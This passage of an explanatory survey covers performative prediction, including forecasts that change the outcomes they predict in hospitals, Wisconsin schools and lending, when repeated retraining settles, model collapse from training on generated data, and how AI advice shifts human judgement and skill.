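How common this is remains unknown. In numerical experiments, van Amsterdam and colleagues found harmful self-fulfilling models without assuming extreme treatment effects, and the AUC sometimes rose by more than 0.1. However, the proof does not cover patients with many features, as real patients have, or the usual case in which doctors already treated patients differently before a model was introduced.

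The reverse argument, that a poor score may hide a success, also needs checking case by case. Van Amsterdam and colleagues make it about an external test of the widely used Epic Sepsis Model. *From Algorithm to Bedside* reports that the model had an AUC of 0.63, missed two thirds of sepsis patients and raised alerts on 18 per cent of all hospitalisations. Suppose the model had caught 80 of every 100 coming cases. The alerts would have had to prevent 70 of those 80 for missed cases to make up two thirds of the 30 that remained. It is much more likely that the model worked badly there.

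### Dropout warnings in Wisconsin

Schools have tried to produce self-defeating forecasts. From 2012 to 2023, Wisconsin's education department ran the Dropout Early Warning System, which estimated each middle-school student's chance of graduating from high school on time. The system sorted students into low-, moderate- and high-risk groups, and the department recommended that schools attend to the high-risk group first. If that attention helps, a high-risk label should make a student less likely to drop out.

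*Difficult Lessons on Social Prediction from Wisconsin Public Schools* (Perdomo, Britton and colleagues, 2023) evaluated the system on about 215,000 eighth-grade students. The system ranked them well. Nearly 97 per cent of the low-risk group graduated on time, compared with 83 per cent of the moderate-risk group and fewer than 70 per cent of the high-risk group. These figures cannot show whether the labels helped, because the groups already differed.

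Perdomo and colleagues used a regression discontinuity design, which compares people just on either side of a cut-off, to isolate the effect of the label. The department had set a threshold of 0.785 and allowed a margin of about 0.03 around each score, so a student scoring just below 0.755 was labelled high risk and one just above it moderate risk. Such students are nearly alike apart from the label, so a jump in graduation rates at 0.755 would measure the label's effect. The comparison covered students within 0.01 of a cut-off, in districts that logged in to the system at least once a year.

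| Change of label | Estimated effect on graduation | 95% confidence interval | Students |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moderate to high risk | +4.8 percentage points | −2.0 to +11.6 | 1,888 |
| Low to moderate risk | +2.2 percentage points | −2.7 to +7.1 | 2,746 |

Both intervals include zero, and the data are too noisy to tell a gain of five points from no gain. A five-point gain would be large, about the difference between a Wisconsin school at the 35th percentile for graduation and one at the 85th. Perdomo and colleagues point out that a 75 per cent interval for the high-risk label excludes zero, but that is a weak standard, and they still write in the abstract of the 2025 conference version that they cannot reliably rule out a null effect.

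Later theory papers present the finding as firmer than it was. In *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction*, Farina and Perdomo (2026) write that the Wisconsin study empirically shows a "discontinuous jump" in graduation at the cut-off, although Perdomo is also an author of that study. Their formula has students at or below the cut-off graduating far more often than students above it. Across all students the reverse is true, as the 97 and 70 per cent figures show, and the study did not establish the formula's pattern close to the cut-off. *Stabilizing Performative Feedback Loops with Minimal Model Deployments* (2026) also cites the study as an example of an intervention that makes an outcome jump. The theorems still hold, because they allow for jumps without needing any particular one to exist, but the study does not demonstrate such a jump in Wisconsin's schools.

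The design measures only the effect of the label, and only for students near a cut-off, so it would miss the effect of any help that counsellors gave after reading the score itself. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* adds that schools had no prescriptive guidance on how to act on the scores, and that nobody systematically recorded what they did. Even a clear jump at the cut-off would not have shown which kind of help had worked.

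The scores also consistently understated students' chances of graduating. Among students who graduated at a rate of 80 per cent, the typical score was about 0.35 for white students and 0.6 for others. These errors of 45 and 20 points are far larger than the estimated effects of the label, so most of the error probably came from the model rather than from successful intervention of the kind in the sepsis example. As a result, a school working down the list would have reached white students before equally at-risk students of other races.

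A label might also discourage the student who gets it. The Markup's *Takeaways from Our Investigation into Wisconsin's Racially Inequitable Dropout Algorithm* (2023) quotes Kennise Perry, a former Milwaukee student who was probably considered high risk: "you're not even giving them a chance, you're already labeling them." The estimates are more consistent with a benefit than a harm, but their intervals include a small harm.

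Better forecasts might not have changed much. Perdomo and colleagues built a second model that used only facts about schools and districts. Of the 11 per cent of students it ranked lowest, 68 per cent graduated, compared with 61 per cent of those ranked lowest by a model that also used individual records. They argue that an intervention that raised the graduation rate by five percentage points would do about as much good in either group. This argument separates the value of a forecast from its accuracy, but it assumes that the help works equally well for any student who is not already very likely to graduate, which the study could not test in detail.

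### Forecasts that nobody acts on

A prediction can change an outcome only if it informs a decision. About a third of Wisconsin's districts did not regularly log in to see their scores, so there was hardly a feedback loop to study there. According to Flagel's (2026) perspective article *Prediction without intervention*, hospital research on missed appointments has the same problem on a larger scale. The article draws on a review of 52 prediction studies published since 2010, which reported accuracy from 52 to 99.44 per cent. The studies rarely evaluated any intervention, and most did not report whether attendance changed.

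An unused model's forecasts can stay accurate for years because they do not affect anyone. A dashboard would then show steady performance even though the model provided no benefit.

When clinics did act on forecasts of missed appointments, attendance improved, so the forecasts were self-defeating in a useful way. In one randomised trial that Flagel cites, staff phoned patients whose forecast risk of missing an appointment was above 15 per cent. These patients missed 22.8 per cent of appointments, compared with 29.2 per cent without the calls. In another, at a health system serving many poorer patients, calls reduced missed appointments from 36 to 33 per cent overall and from 42 to 36 per cent among Black patients.

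The trials do not show how much the forecasting contributed. Reminders sent to everyone also improve attendance, and no study has directly compared targeted with untargeted reminders. Some clinics instead use the forecasts to overbook, giving a second patient the slot of someone they expect to miss it. This protects the clinic's schedule but does not help the first patient attend. If both patients come and have to wait longer, they could become less willing to come next time, though Flagel reports no measurement of this.

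As a remedy, Flagel proposes connecting prediction, outreach and measurement, but acknowledges that this creates a new problem. Once staff contact everyone at high risk, the link between risk and outcome weakens in the data. Routine retraining on that data would then produce a model that discounts the risk as if it no longer mattered, so Flagel wants clinics to randomise part of what they do.

### Why accuracy cannot settle the matter

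Some forecasts seem impossible to get right. *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (2025) gives a stylised example from the Covid-19 pandemic. If the forecast chance of a large outbreak is above 50 per cent, the government imposes social distancing, which prevents the outbreak. Otherwise the government does nothing and the outbreak happens, so no single number can be correct.

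Perdomo's guarantee that a forecaster can always find accurate predictions holds even here, because the forecaster may randomise. The method issues forecasts one at a time, choosing each so that past errors on similar cases cancel out, and then picks at random among the rules it has used. Its error shrinks with the square root of the number of observations. In the outbreak example, the forecaster could announce 50 per cent half the time and slightly more than 50 per cent the other half. Outbreaks would then follow half of the announcements, as forecast. Yet the announcements would be useless to the government, and each outbreak would have happened only because the announced number fell on the wrong side of the threshold.

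A conditional forecast works better here. A forecaster can predict that an outbreak will follow without distancing but not with it. The government's decision doesn't make either prediction false, and the government can use both to see what its choice will do.

An accurate forecast can also have a large error, as the lender's 50 per cent for everyone did. In Perdomo's own example, an event's probability is one percentage point above any forecast up to 50 per cent and one point below any higher forecast. A forecast of 30 per cent produces a probability of 31 per cent, and a forecast of 70 per cent produces 69 per cent, so no single forecast is exactly right. An even mix of forecasts at and just above 50 per cent is right on average, and its one-point errors cancel in any check that treats such close forecasts alike. Yet its expected squared error is about 0.25, the highest possible in this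 example. A forecast of zero is one point too low, but its expected squared error is only 0.01.

Like calibration, low error after deployment is an inadequate basis for choosing a forecast. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner explain that an organisation can lower this error by learning more about people as they are or by steering them towards more predictable behaviour, and the error alone does not show which it has done. In Perdomo's example, forecasts of zero and 100 per cent both have a squared error of 0.01. If the event is a patient's death, one in 100 patients dies after a forecast of zero and 99 in 100 die after a forecast of 100 per cent.

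To prefer the first, someone has to put a value on survival. *Making Decisions under Outcome Performativity* (2022) notes that the objective can include such a value by rewarding favourable outcomes as well as accurate predictions, and uses school early-warning systems as an example. But if high-risk labels bring students extra help, an objective that rewards only graduation will favour labelling every student high risk, including those who would have graduated anyway.

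## When repeated retraining settles down and when it does not

When a model's forecasts drift away from outcomes, most organisations retrain it on newer data. If using the model caused the drift, the retrained version will shift the data again. Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020) named this effect performative prediction and worked out when repeated retraining settles down.

### Stable and optimal models

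In this theory, a model is a list of d numbers, its parameters, written θ. For a credit score, these are the weights on income, debts and so on. A record z holds one person's features and outcome, and the loss ℓ(z; θ) measures how badly the model fits that record.

The distribution map, D(θ), gives the population of records that would result if an organisation deployed model θ. The organisation does not know this map and can only deploy a model and collect samples from the resulting population.

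Performative risk is a model's average loss on the records that its own deployment brings about:

PR(θ) = E[ℓ(z; θ)], where z comes from D(θ).

A performatively stable model, which retraining returns unchanged, is one that no other model beats on the records it has brought about:

θ_S minimises E[ℓ(z; θ)] over θ, where z comes from D(θ_S).

A model is performatively optimal if it has the lowest performative risk of all:

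θ_O minimises PR(θ) over θ.

The best model can differ between a test of stability, which compares all models on one set of records, and a test of optimality, which compares each model on the records it would itself produce. If the lender's model consists only of the forecast p, which leads to a default rate of 0.05 + 0.5p, its performative risk under squared-error loss is 0.05 + 0.4p.

| Model | Forecast | Defaults that follow | Average squared error |
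|---|---|---|---|
| First model, fitted to borrowers at the standard rate | 5% | 7.5% | 0.07 |
| Stable model | 10% | 10% | 0.09 |
| Optimal model | 0% | 5% | 0.05 |

The stable forecast is exactly right on average but has the largest error in the table. The optimal forecast is too low, but it keeps interest rates down, so fewer people default, and a population with few defaults is easier to predict. Borrowers benefit in this case, but they may not in others, because "optimal" means only that the forecast minimises prediction loss. In a riskier town, where the default rate is 0.45 + 0.5p, the stable forecast is 90 per cent and the optimal one is 100 per cent, which raises actual defaults to 95 per cent.

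An organisation can check stability by deploying a model, retraining it and seeing whether it changes. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues, 2026) explains that optimality is much harder to certify, because the organisation would have to know how every other model would perform after its own deployment. This is probably why most of the theory concerns stability, even though the optimum has the lower loss.

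### The theorem of 2020

The lender's forecast starts at 5 per cent, and retraining moves it to 7.5, 8.75 and then 9.4 per cent, halving the distance to 10 per cent each time. A theorem by Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues extends this convergence result to models with many parameters, using three constants.

The sensitivity, ε, is the most the data distribution can shift, in earth mover's distance, when the parameters change by one unit. Earth mover's distance is the least work (mass times distance) needed to reshape one distribution into another. The smoothness, β, limits how fast the slope of the loss changes as the record or the parameters change. The strong convexity, γ, is the minimum curvature of the loss, which measures how firmly the data determine the best model.

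Suppose the organisation moves its parameters by one unit. The data then move by at most ε, which tilts the slope of the loss by at most εβ. Since the loss curves upwards at a rate of at least γ, its lowest point moves by at most

ρ = εβ/γ.

One trip round the loop therefore returns at most a fraction ρ of the change, so the size of the gain cannot exceed ρ. If ρ is below 1, exactly one model is stable, and retraining approaches it from any starting point. For the lender, ε is 0.5 and β and γ are both 2, so ρ is 0.5, the same as the gain.

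ρ measures only the size of the gain, not its sign, so a balancing loop with a gain of −0.5 also has a ρ of 0.5. ρ is also a worst case over all models and directions, so a loop with ρ above 1 may still settle. But Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues proved that no higher threshold would guarantee settling, because for any ρ of 1 or more, there is some loop in which retraining fails to settle.

The curvature of the loss matters more here than in ordinary machine learning. Suppose a model has one parameter, θ, between −1 and 1. The outcome is a tiny positive multiple of the deployed θ, and the loss is that outcome times the new θ. The loss is a straight line in the new θ, so the best model is always at one end of the range, on the opposite side from the last one. Retraining therefore jumps between 1 and −1 however weak the feedback is. Farina and Perdomo note that the two most common losses, squared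 error and log loss, are not strongly convex on individual records when a model has several features. The theorem covers these losses only if the developer adds a regulariser, a penalty on large parameters.

Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues also showed that stable and optimal models lie close together when feedback is weak and curvature is strong. Their upper limit on the distance between the two can be well above the actual distance. For the lender, the limit is 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1, while the actual distance is 0.1.

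### A cut-off at one half

The theorem requires D(θ) to change smoothly. To show what a jump can do, Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues use a model that consists of a single forecast between 0 and 1, again with squared error. Every outcome is 0 if the forecast is 1/2 or more and 1 if it is lower, which makes this a minimal version of the Covid outbreak forecast.

If the first forecast is 0, every outcome is 1, so retraining gives a forecast of 1. Once the organisation deploys that forecast, every outcome is 0, and retraining gives 0. The forecasts alternate between 0 and 1 forever, each with the largest possible error. No stable model exists, because any forecast of 1/2 or more leads to a retrained forecast of 0, and any lower forecast leads to 1. The optimal forecast is 1/2, with a squared error of 1/4.

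In the same setup, Farina and Perdomo retrain on all past outcomes instead of only the latest. Each new forecast is then the average of the outcomes so far. Starting from 0, the forecasts run 0, 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/2, 2/5, 1/2, 3/7 and approach 1/2. Each new batch counts for less than the one before, so the swings shrink toward zero even though no single stable model exists.

They regard such jumps as common in practice, since doctors and schools often act when a score crosses a threshold. But a jump in one person's treatment need not cause a jump in the population. Mahrous and Di Pietro (2026), in *Conformal Prediction at Performative Equilibrium*, describe a lender that approves everyone above a cut-off. A small change in the cut-off affects the decision only for applicants whose scores lie between the old and new values. If a loan changes a person's chance of default by λ, and the density of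 applicants never exceeds B, the data respond with a strength of at most λB.

With λ at 0.1 and scores spread evenly from 0 to 1, the strength is 0.1. If half of all applicants score within a band one twentieth of the scale wide, B is 10 and the strength can reach 1. Cut-offs are therefore dangerous mainly where many people have almost the same score. The one-half example is the extreme case, because everyone has the same forecast.

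Strong feedback also makes uncertainty harder to measure. Conformal prediction gives each case a set of possible outcomes, built to contain the true one at a chosen rate, such as 90 per cent. Mahrous and Di Pietro asked when this rate can still hold at the stable model. If the data respond to the model with a strength of 1 or more, no method can guarantee the rate from finite data for every such population, except by listing every possible outcome. Below 1, the data required grow as 1/(1 − strength)². A strength of 0.5 requires about four times as much data as a system without feedback, and a strength of 0.9 about 100 times as much.

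### Beyond a gain of one

If D(θ) is smooth and the parameters have a limited range, a stable model exists even when ρ is far above 1. Retraining may not find it, and *On the Computational Complexity of Performative Prediction* (Anagnostides, Chauhan and colleagues, 2026) showed that the problem is hard for any method. Finding a stable model is PPAD-complete even when ρ is only slightly above 1. PPAD-complete problems always have a solution, but nobody knows a fast general method for finding it. Another example is finding a Nash equilibrium, a set of strategies from which no player gains by deviating alone.

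The difficulty remains with squared error and a population that responds linearly. How close to 1 the hard cases begin depends on the accuracy required. At an accuracy of 0.001, there are hard cases with ρ no higher than about 1.07. Anagnostides and colleagues also proved, without relying on any unproved conjecture, that any method needs exponentially many rounds of retraining in the worst case.

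These statements describe the worst case in many dimensions. A lender whose model is a single number can find a stable value by repeatedly halving the interval that contains it. An organisation can also bring ρ below 1 by adding a regulariser, which increases γ. Anagnostides and colleagues warn that this may eliminate the meaningful stable models, since a strong enough regulariser makes almost any model stable by making it nearly constant.

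Farina and Perdomo avoid the difficulty by not settling on a single model. They use online learning, in which an algorithm updates its model after each observation. The algorithm's regret is its total loss minus the total loss of the fixed model that would have done best on the same data. A no-regret algorithm's regret grows more slowly than the number of observations, so its average regret per observation shrinks towards zero. Gradient descent, which moves the parameters a small step down the slope of the loss each time, is no-regret if the steps are the right size and the loss is convex (bowl-shaped, possibly with flat parts).

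The guarantee holds even against an opponent who sees each model before choosing the data. A population that reacts to the model can do no worse than such an opponent, so D(θ) may take any form, including one with jumps. If the organisation keeps all T models and draws one at random for each new case, switching to any single model would not lower the average loss on the resulting records by much. The expected reduction is at most the regret divided by T. In the one-half example, this mixture is stable, but nearly all its models forecast something close to 1/2, so it gives almost no information about the outcome.

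For convex losses, the shortfall shrinks in proportion to 1/√T, so an accuracy of 0.01 takes on the order of 10,000 deployments. *Stabilizing Performative Feedback Loops with Minimal Model Deployments* notes that a large platform may collect hundreds of thousands of data points a day yet release a new model only a few dozen times a year. The paper gives an algorithm that repeatedly cuts away part of the space of possible models and needs only about d·log(1/accuracy) deployments, ignoring constants and smaller factors. It also proves that no method can do much better when high accuracy is required. When ρ is at most 1, averaging the parameters of the resulting mixture gives a single stable model.

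With ten parameters and an accuracy of 0.01, the formula gives about 46 deployments. A platform could complete these in a year or two, but a lender that retrains annually would need about 46 years. For a model with a million parameters, the formula gives millions of deployments. The method therefore suits small scoring models on platforms that redeploy often, but most systems that decide about loans, benefits or treatment are updated too slowly for it.

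### Being judged by a random model

Under a stable mixture, each person gets a prediction from one model drawn at random. Farina and Perdomo describe how this would work with the Wisconsin dropout scores. Each student would respond to the score they receive, and stability would hold only on average across all students. Two students with identical records could receive different scores, and one might get extra help while the other did not.

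A lottery is easy to defend when there isn't enough help for everyone and nobody has a stronger claim. It is harder to defend to a loan applicant whom another model in the mixture would have accepted. A truthful explanation of the refusal would have to mention the random draw, and an appeal would be meaningless unless the lender had recorded which model it used. If the lender drew a model again for each application, people could keep applying until one accepted them.

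Random draws do benefit the people judged in one way. They create comparable groups who received different decisions, which provides evidence of the decisions' effects. But the theory assumes that people react only to the score they receive. If applicants learn which models are in the mixture and prepare for all of them, the data will reflect a response to the whole mixture, and the guarantee no longer applies as stated.

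### Data the model does not influence

A simpler way to calm a loop is to train partly on records that the model had no part in producing. Lee and Zrnic (2026), in *Partially Performative Prediction*, let a share α of the data come from such a source. The condition for retraining to settle then weakens to

(1 − α)εβ/γ < 1.

A loop with ρ = 1.5 meets this condition once slightly more than a third of its data comes from outside the loop. If the outside world is changing, the stable model also moves, and retraining lags behind it. Lee and Zrnic show that the accumulated extra loss grows with the total distance the stable model has moved, so retraining works well under slow drift but not under rapid fluctuation.

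Outside data make the model steadier, but they also change where the loop settles and make the forecast somewhat less accurate for the lender's own borrowers. Suppose half the lender's records come from outside borrowers paying the standard rate, of whom 5 per cent default. The lender's forecast then settles at 6.7 per cent instead of 10, while 8.3 per cent of its own borrowers default.

Hardt (2026) argues in *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals* that even a weak outside influence can prevail over strong feedback. In his example, a platform predicts how long people will watch each video. Viewing time depends partly on the video's quality, which is the stable signal, and partly on the prediction, because the platform features videos with high predictions more prominently. If the feedback has a strength of 3, plain retraining makes the predictions grow without limit. A penalty on large predictions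 divides the feedback's effective strength by 1 plus the penalty, so a penalty of 6 reduces it to 3/7. The predictions then settle in proportion to quality, so they rank the videos correctly, although the predicted viewing times are wrong.

The result depends on feedback being equally strong for every video. Without a penalty, each video's prediction settles at its quality signal divided by 1 minus its feedback strength. A video with a signal of 1.0 and feedback of 0.5 gets a stable prediction of 2.0, while one with a signal of 0.8 and feedback of 0.7 gets about 2.7, so the worse video ranks first. Hardt acknowledges that uneven feedback can make the stable predictions diverge from the signal. Prominence surely helps some videos more than others on real platforms, so the hopeful conclusion needs testing there.

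### Training on a model's own output

A generative model, such as a language model, produces new examples of the kind it learned from. If its successor learns only from those examples, D(θ) is the model's own output. With unlimited samples, retraining would return the same model, so every model would be stable, including bad ones, and the gain would be exactly 1. Finite samples add a new random error in each generation, and nothing corrects these errors, so the models gradually lose information about the original data. This loss is one meaning of "model collapse".

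The simplest case has a normal distribution (a bell curve) in place of a language model. Draw n = 100 numbers from it, calculate their mean and variance, draw 100 new numbers from a bell curve with those values, and repeat. The numbers in a sample lie closer to their own mean than to the true one. Dividing their squared deviations by n therefore understates the variance by a factor of 1 − 1/n on average. After 100 generations the expected variance is

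0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.37

of the original. The other 63 per cent has become uncertainty about where the centre is, because the mean takes a random step in every generation.

The average variance over many runs overstates what a typical run keeps, because a few runs keep a large variance. In half the runs, less than about 13 per cent of the original variance remains after 100 generations. Dividing by n − 1 when estimating the variance removes the bias and holds the average at 100 per cent, but half the runs still fall below about 36 per cent. *A Probabilistic Perspective on Model Collapse* (2025) therefore argues for judging collapse by the single run, since a company trains one sequence of language models and cannot average over thousands.

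Rare cases disappear first. If one item in 100 belongs to some category, a sample of 100 items has a 37 per cent chance of missing that category entirely. A model that only reproduces the frequencies in its sample will then never produce that category again. Real models may also go wrong because the family of models cannot represent the data or because training fails to find the best member of the family, and *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (2026) lists both sources of error alongside sampling.

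### Replacing old data or adding to them

In a 2024 *Nature* paper, Shumailov and colleagues reported that models trained on successive generations of model output first lose the rare cases in the original data, and later produce output that bears little resemblance to it. In their setting, each generation's output replaced the data before it. Gerstgrasser and colleagues, also in 2024, instead kept the original data, added each generation's output to it, and found that the error stayed bounded.

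*Model Collapse Is Avoidable Even as Real Data Vanishes* (Turgeman and Tirer, 2026) proves that, in the bell curve example, the expected loss of variance never exceeds twice the first generation's loss when data accumulate. With 100 real numbers at the start, at least 98 per cent of the variance remains on average, even if every later number comes from a model. Under replacement, 37 per cent remains after 100 generations and the decline continues. Accumulation limits the loss because each new batch forms a smaller part of the whole, which is also why the 0, 1, 0, 1 example settled down.

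Accumulation limits the damage, but only new real data can correct the errors in the first sample. Turgeman and Tirer assume that nobody can tell real items from generated ones, so training treats them alike. In each round, the new real data makes up some share of all the data accumulated so far. The model approaches the truth if and only if these shares add up to infinity over time. Any fixed percentage of real data in each batch is enough. With batches of equal size, the percentage may even fall towards zero in proportion to 1/log t, where t is the number of rounds, but not as fast as 1/√t.

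Eventual convergence may be of little use to a developer who trains only a few generations. Turgeman and Tirer find that the estimated mean converges at the best possible rate when less than half of each batch is generated, and ever more slowly as that share rises above half. In Hardt's calculation for language models, if 10 per cent of each addition is real data, the initial error falls roughly as t to the power −0.1, where t is the number of rounds, so halving the error takes about 1,000 times as many rounds.

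In Hardt's formulas, keeping all the data also slows the decline of the initial error, because the mistakes of early models stay in the training set along with the real data. If the developer instead discards old data and trains each time on a fresh mix that is 10 per cent real, the initial error shrinks by a tenth every round, which is far faster. This comparison assumes unlimited samples, so it leaves out the sampling error that makes discarding old data dangerous. It suggests that the best policy is to keep the real data and drop old generated data, but that requires a reliable way to tell them apart, which Turgeman and Tirer consider unrealistic.

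### Where the dispute stands

Researchers still disagree despite these results, partly because they use "collapse" to mean different things. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, read 28 papers and found eight definitions. Under one, any increase in error compared with training on real data counts as collapse, while under another the error has to grow without limit. They describe an image generator whose error doubled by the fifth generation and then levelled off. One team called this collapse, and another took the same graph as evidence that accumulating data prevents it.

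The pessimistic view still has support in 2026. *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* holds that even a small proportion of synthetic data can induce collapse. *Context Collapse* (2026) cites a proof that as little as 0.1 per cent can stop a model from improving as its training data grow. This seems to contradict Turgeman and Tirer, but the loops probably differ. If the synthetic data come from a fixed, flawed source, adding more of the same mixture can never remove the flaw. In Turgeman and Tirer's setting, the latest model generates the data, so the data improve as the model does.

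Other recent work also finds that stability depends on the source of the synthetic data. *When Does Model Collapse Occur in Structured Interactive Learning?* (2026) studies networks of models that learn from one another. A model in such a network can train only on synthetic data without collapsing if the model supplying the data draws only on stable sources. Collapse spreads through the network from models without such sources. *Screening Collapse under Recursive Synthetic Data* (2026) finds that stability depends on the quality of the first model, the share of real data retained and the growth of the sample.

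Schaeffer and colleagues make the stronger case, which is that catastrophic collapse is unlikely. Existing internet text remains available after a model is trained, and developers filter what they collect. Collapse would also be slow. In a simple counting model, the expected number of generations before everything collapses into one category grows in proportion to the number of samples. With the roughly one quadrillion tokens (word fragments) of text thought to exist, collapse would take trillions of generations.

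The case against collapse is much weaker for rare material. Schaeffer and colleagues themselves expect future models to lose some of the tails of the data, meaning its rare cases, and say that nobody knows how much or how fast. A minority dialect or an uncommon disease may have only a few hundred examples in a large collection, and its survival depends on those examples rather than on the collection's total size. Average error can keep falling while such cases disappear, so the continued improvement of leading models is good evidence against general collapse but weak evidence about whether rare cases are being lost.

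### What the theorems hold fixed

The basic theory assumes that a population has no memory. Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues require that deploying the same model at two different times produces the same distribution of data. As Kehrenberg and colleagues put it, the environment responds to each model as though it were the first. A borrower who still has a default caused by last year's interest rates breaks this assumption. Later work relaxes it. Farina and Perdomo extend their result to data that depend on the whole history of deployments, and Lee and Zrnic let outside conditions change.

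The loss, the categories and the decision rule are still fixed, as they were in the five loops. D(θ) depends implicitly on the decision rule, because people respond to what the lender does with a score, so changing the cut-off will change the data that the same parameters lead to. If the lender redefines default, a model that was stable under the old labels will probably not be stable under the new ones. Changing the loss alters β and γ as well as the model that training is meant to find.

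Each of these decisions moves the point that retraining was heading towards, and may change ρ. In a slow loop, such as the lender's at a gain of 0.9, the credit committee will probably make several such decisions before retraining settles.

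## How using a model changes the judgement of the people who use it

The theorems on retraining also assume that the people who act on a model's output do not change. A loan officer who has read forecasts for five years may have changed in several ways. Deference means following the forecast on the current application against one's own reading of the file. Carry-over means judging later applications differently, even before seeing a forecast, because the officer has absorbed the model's tendencies. Loss of skill means that the officer can no longer assess a file well alone, for lack of practice.

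Deference, carry-over and lost skill need different remedies. Hiding the forecast until the loan officer has written down an opinion prevents deference. It doesn't correct carry-over, because the officer's own opinion has already shifted. A lost skill comes back only with practice.

### Deference to advice on the case at hand

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) defines automation bias as relying too much on automated outputs while discounting information that contradicts them. People may follow wrong advice, or overlook a problem because the system did not flag it.

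*Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026) reviews experiments on how people respond when a decision aid gives a wrong suggestion or misses something. In one, 27 radiologists rated mammograms alongside suggestions that they believed came from an AI product. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of correct ratings fell from about 80 per cent to 20 per cent among inexperienced readers, and from 82 per cent to 46 per cent among very experienced ones. In another, ten breast-screening readers looked at cancers that the software had missed. Their median detection rate was 71 per cent when they worked alone and 39 per cent with the software. Both experiments used far more errors than a clinic would meet, so they show that experts are susceptible but do not measure how much harm occurs in practice.

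People can also defer to a model too little. Sánchez describes a trial in which physicians scored 76 per cent on difficult cases with access to the language model GPT-4 and 74 per cent without it, while GPT-4 alone scored 92 per cent. The trial did not measure why physicians with access to GPT-4 scored lower than GPT-4 alone.

Field evidence from child welfare is more encouraging. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, studied hotline staff who decide which reports of maltreatment to pursue. Staff changed their decisions once they had a risk score. But they followed it less often when the displayed score was a wrong estimate of the risk, even though overriding it required a supervisor's approval. One likely reason is that staff also have information from the call, whereas the radiologists had only the image.

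### Sad faces, happy faces and a network that exaggerates

Carry-over is harder to detect because it shows in judgements people make before they see any advice. Glickman and Sharot (2024) isolated it in experiments with 1,401 participants, reported in *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*.

In the main experiment, 50 people saw arrays of 12 faces for half a second each and judged whether the faces were on average more sad or more happy. Half the arrays were more sad, but participants chose "more sad" for 53 per cent. Glickman and Sharot trained an image-recognition network on these 5,000 answers and tested it on 300 new arrays, half of them again more sad. The network classified 65 per cent of these as "more sad".

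When trained on correct labels, the network classified 96 per cent of new arrays correctly. The exaggeration came from noise in the human answers, which were right only 63 per cent of the time. Training rewards a network for matching as many labels as possible. When an array gives little clue to the label a person chose, the best guess is the label people chose more often overall. If the arrays gave no clue at all and people answered "more sad" 53 per cent of the time, the network would match the most labels by always answering "more sad". Glickman and Sharot tested this explanation by changing the labels. Bias here is the percentage of "more sad" answers minus 50.

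| Training labels | Labels that are correct | Bias in the labels | Bias in the network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 100% | 0 | 1 |
| Correct, with a slight tilt | 97% | 3 | 3 |
| Participants' answers | 63% | 3 | 15 |
| Random, with a slight tilt | 50% | 3 | 50 |

The same three-point bias did almost no damage when the labels were clean but dominated completely when they were random. Inconsistency lets a small shared prejudice grow, so a lender that trains a model on its officers' judgements should worry about inconsistency as well as prejudice.

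A new group of 50 people then judged 150 arrays alone and chose "more sad" for 49.9 per cent of them. For the next 300 arrays, they gave an answer, saw the network's answer and could change their own. When the network disagreed, they deferred to it and changed their answer 33 per cent of the time. Their first answers, which they gave before seeing the network's, also shifted, from 51 per cent "more sad" in the first block of 50 arrays to 61 per cent in the last block.

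Three other groups of 50 did the same task with a different source of answers or a false description of it.

| Actual source | What participants believed | Switched when the source disagreed | Rise in "more sad" first answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network | AI | 33% | 6.4 points |
| Network | Another person | 17% | 3.9 points |
| People | AI | 32% | 2.5 points |
| People | Another person | 11% | 0.9 points (not significant) |

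A separate group gave the human answers after studying the first participants' answers, as the network had, and chose "more sad" 55 per cent of the time. People passed on the bias without enlarging it much, and participants who knew they were seeing other people's answers did not adopt it.

How often participants switched to another answer depended mostly on how its source was described. They switched about a third of the time when they believed the answer came from AI, whether or not it did. How far their own judgement moved depended more on the actual source, probably because the network's answers had a larger and more consistent bias. People who mistook human answers for AI switched almost as often as those who saw the real network's answers, but their own judgement moved less than half as far.

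An accurate system improved people's judgement in the same way. In a second experiment, 120 participants estimated what percentage of moving dots was travelling to the right. After they worked with an algorithm that was always correct, their own estimates were off by an average of 13.5 points, down from 15.0. After they worked with one that overstated the percentage by 25 points, they overestimated it by an average of 2.7 points, up from 0.6. Their average error hardly changed, so a test of accuracy alone would have missed this shift. Participants also believed that the biased algorithm had influenced them less than the accurate one, although the two effects were equally large.

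Carry-over also appeared with a commercial image generator, Stable Diffusion. When Glickman and Sharot asked it for pictures of financial managers, 85 per cent of the pictures showed white men. Participants picked a white man as the most likely financial manager in 32 per cent of trials before seeing these pictures and in 38 per cent afterwards. A control group that saw abstract patterns did not shift.

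The faces experiment ran the loop only once. The labels used to train the network had a three-point bias, and the answers of people who used it had an average bias of six points, so a second network trained on those answers would have started from worse labels. That suggests a gain of about 2, but the conditions favoured growth, because participants saw each array for half a second and never saw the correct answer. People working alone lost most of their bias after the first block. A lender that learns which loans defaulted can also use those results to correct its judgement. Glickman and Sharot leave open how long the acquired bias lasts.

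### Colonoscopy with the software switched off

A loss of skill can be detected only when people work without the model. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) reports results from four Polish centres that introduced software to highlight possible polyps during bowel examinations. The centres switched the software on or off according to the date, so the same doctors still worked without it on some days. In the three months before its introduction, 19 doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, in 28.4 per cent of 795 examinations. In the three months after, they found at least one in 22.4 per cent of 648 examinations done without the software, a fall of 6 percentage points (95 per cent confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5).

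Disuse is an unlikely cause of this result, which many people cite as evidence of deskilling. The doctors had 28 years of experience on average, and they did almost as many unaided examinations as before. If the software was responsible, it more likely changed how carefully they looked on days without it. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that doctors became less motivated and less focused.

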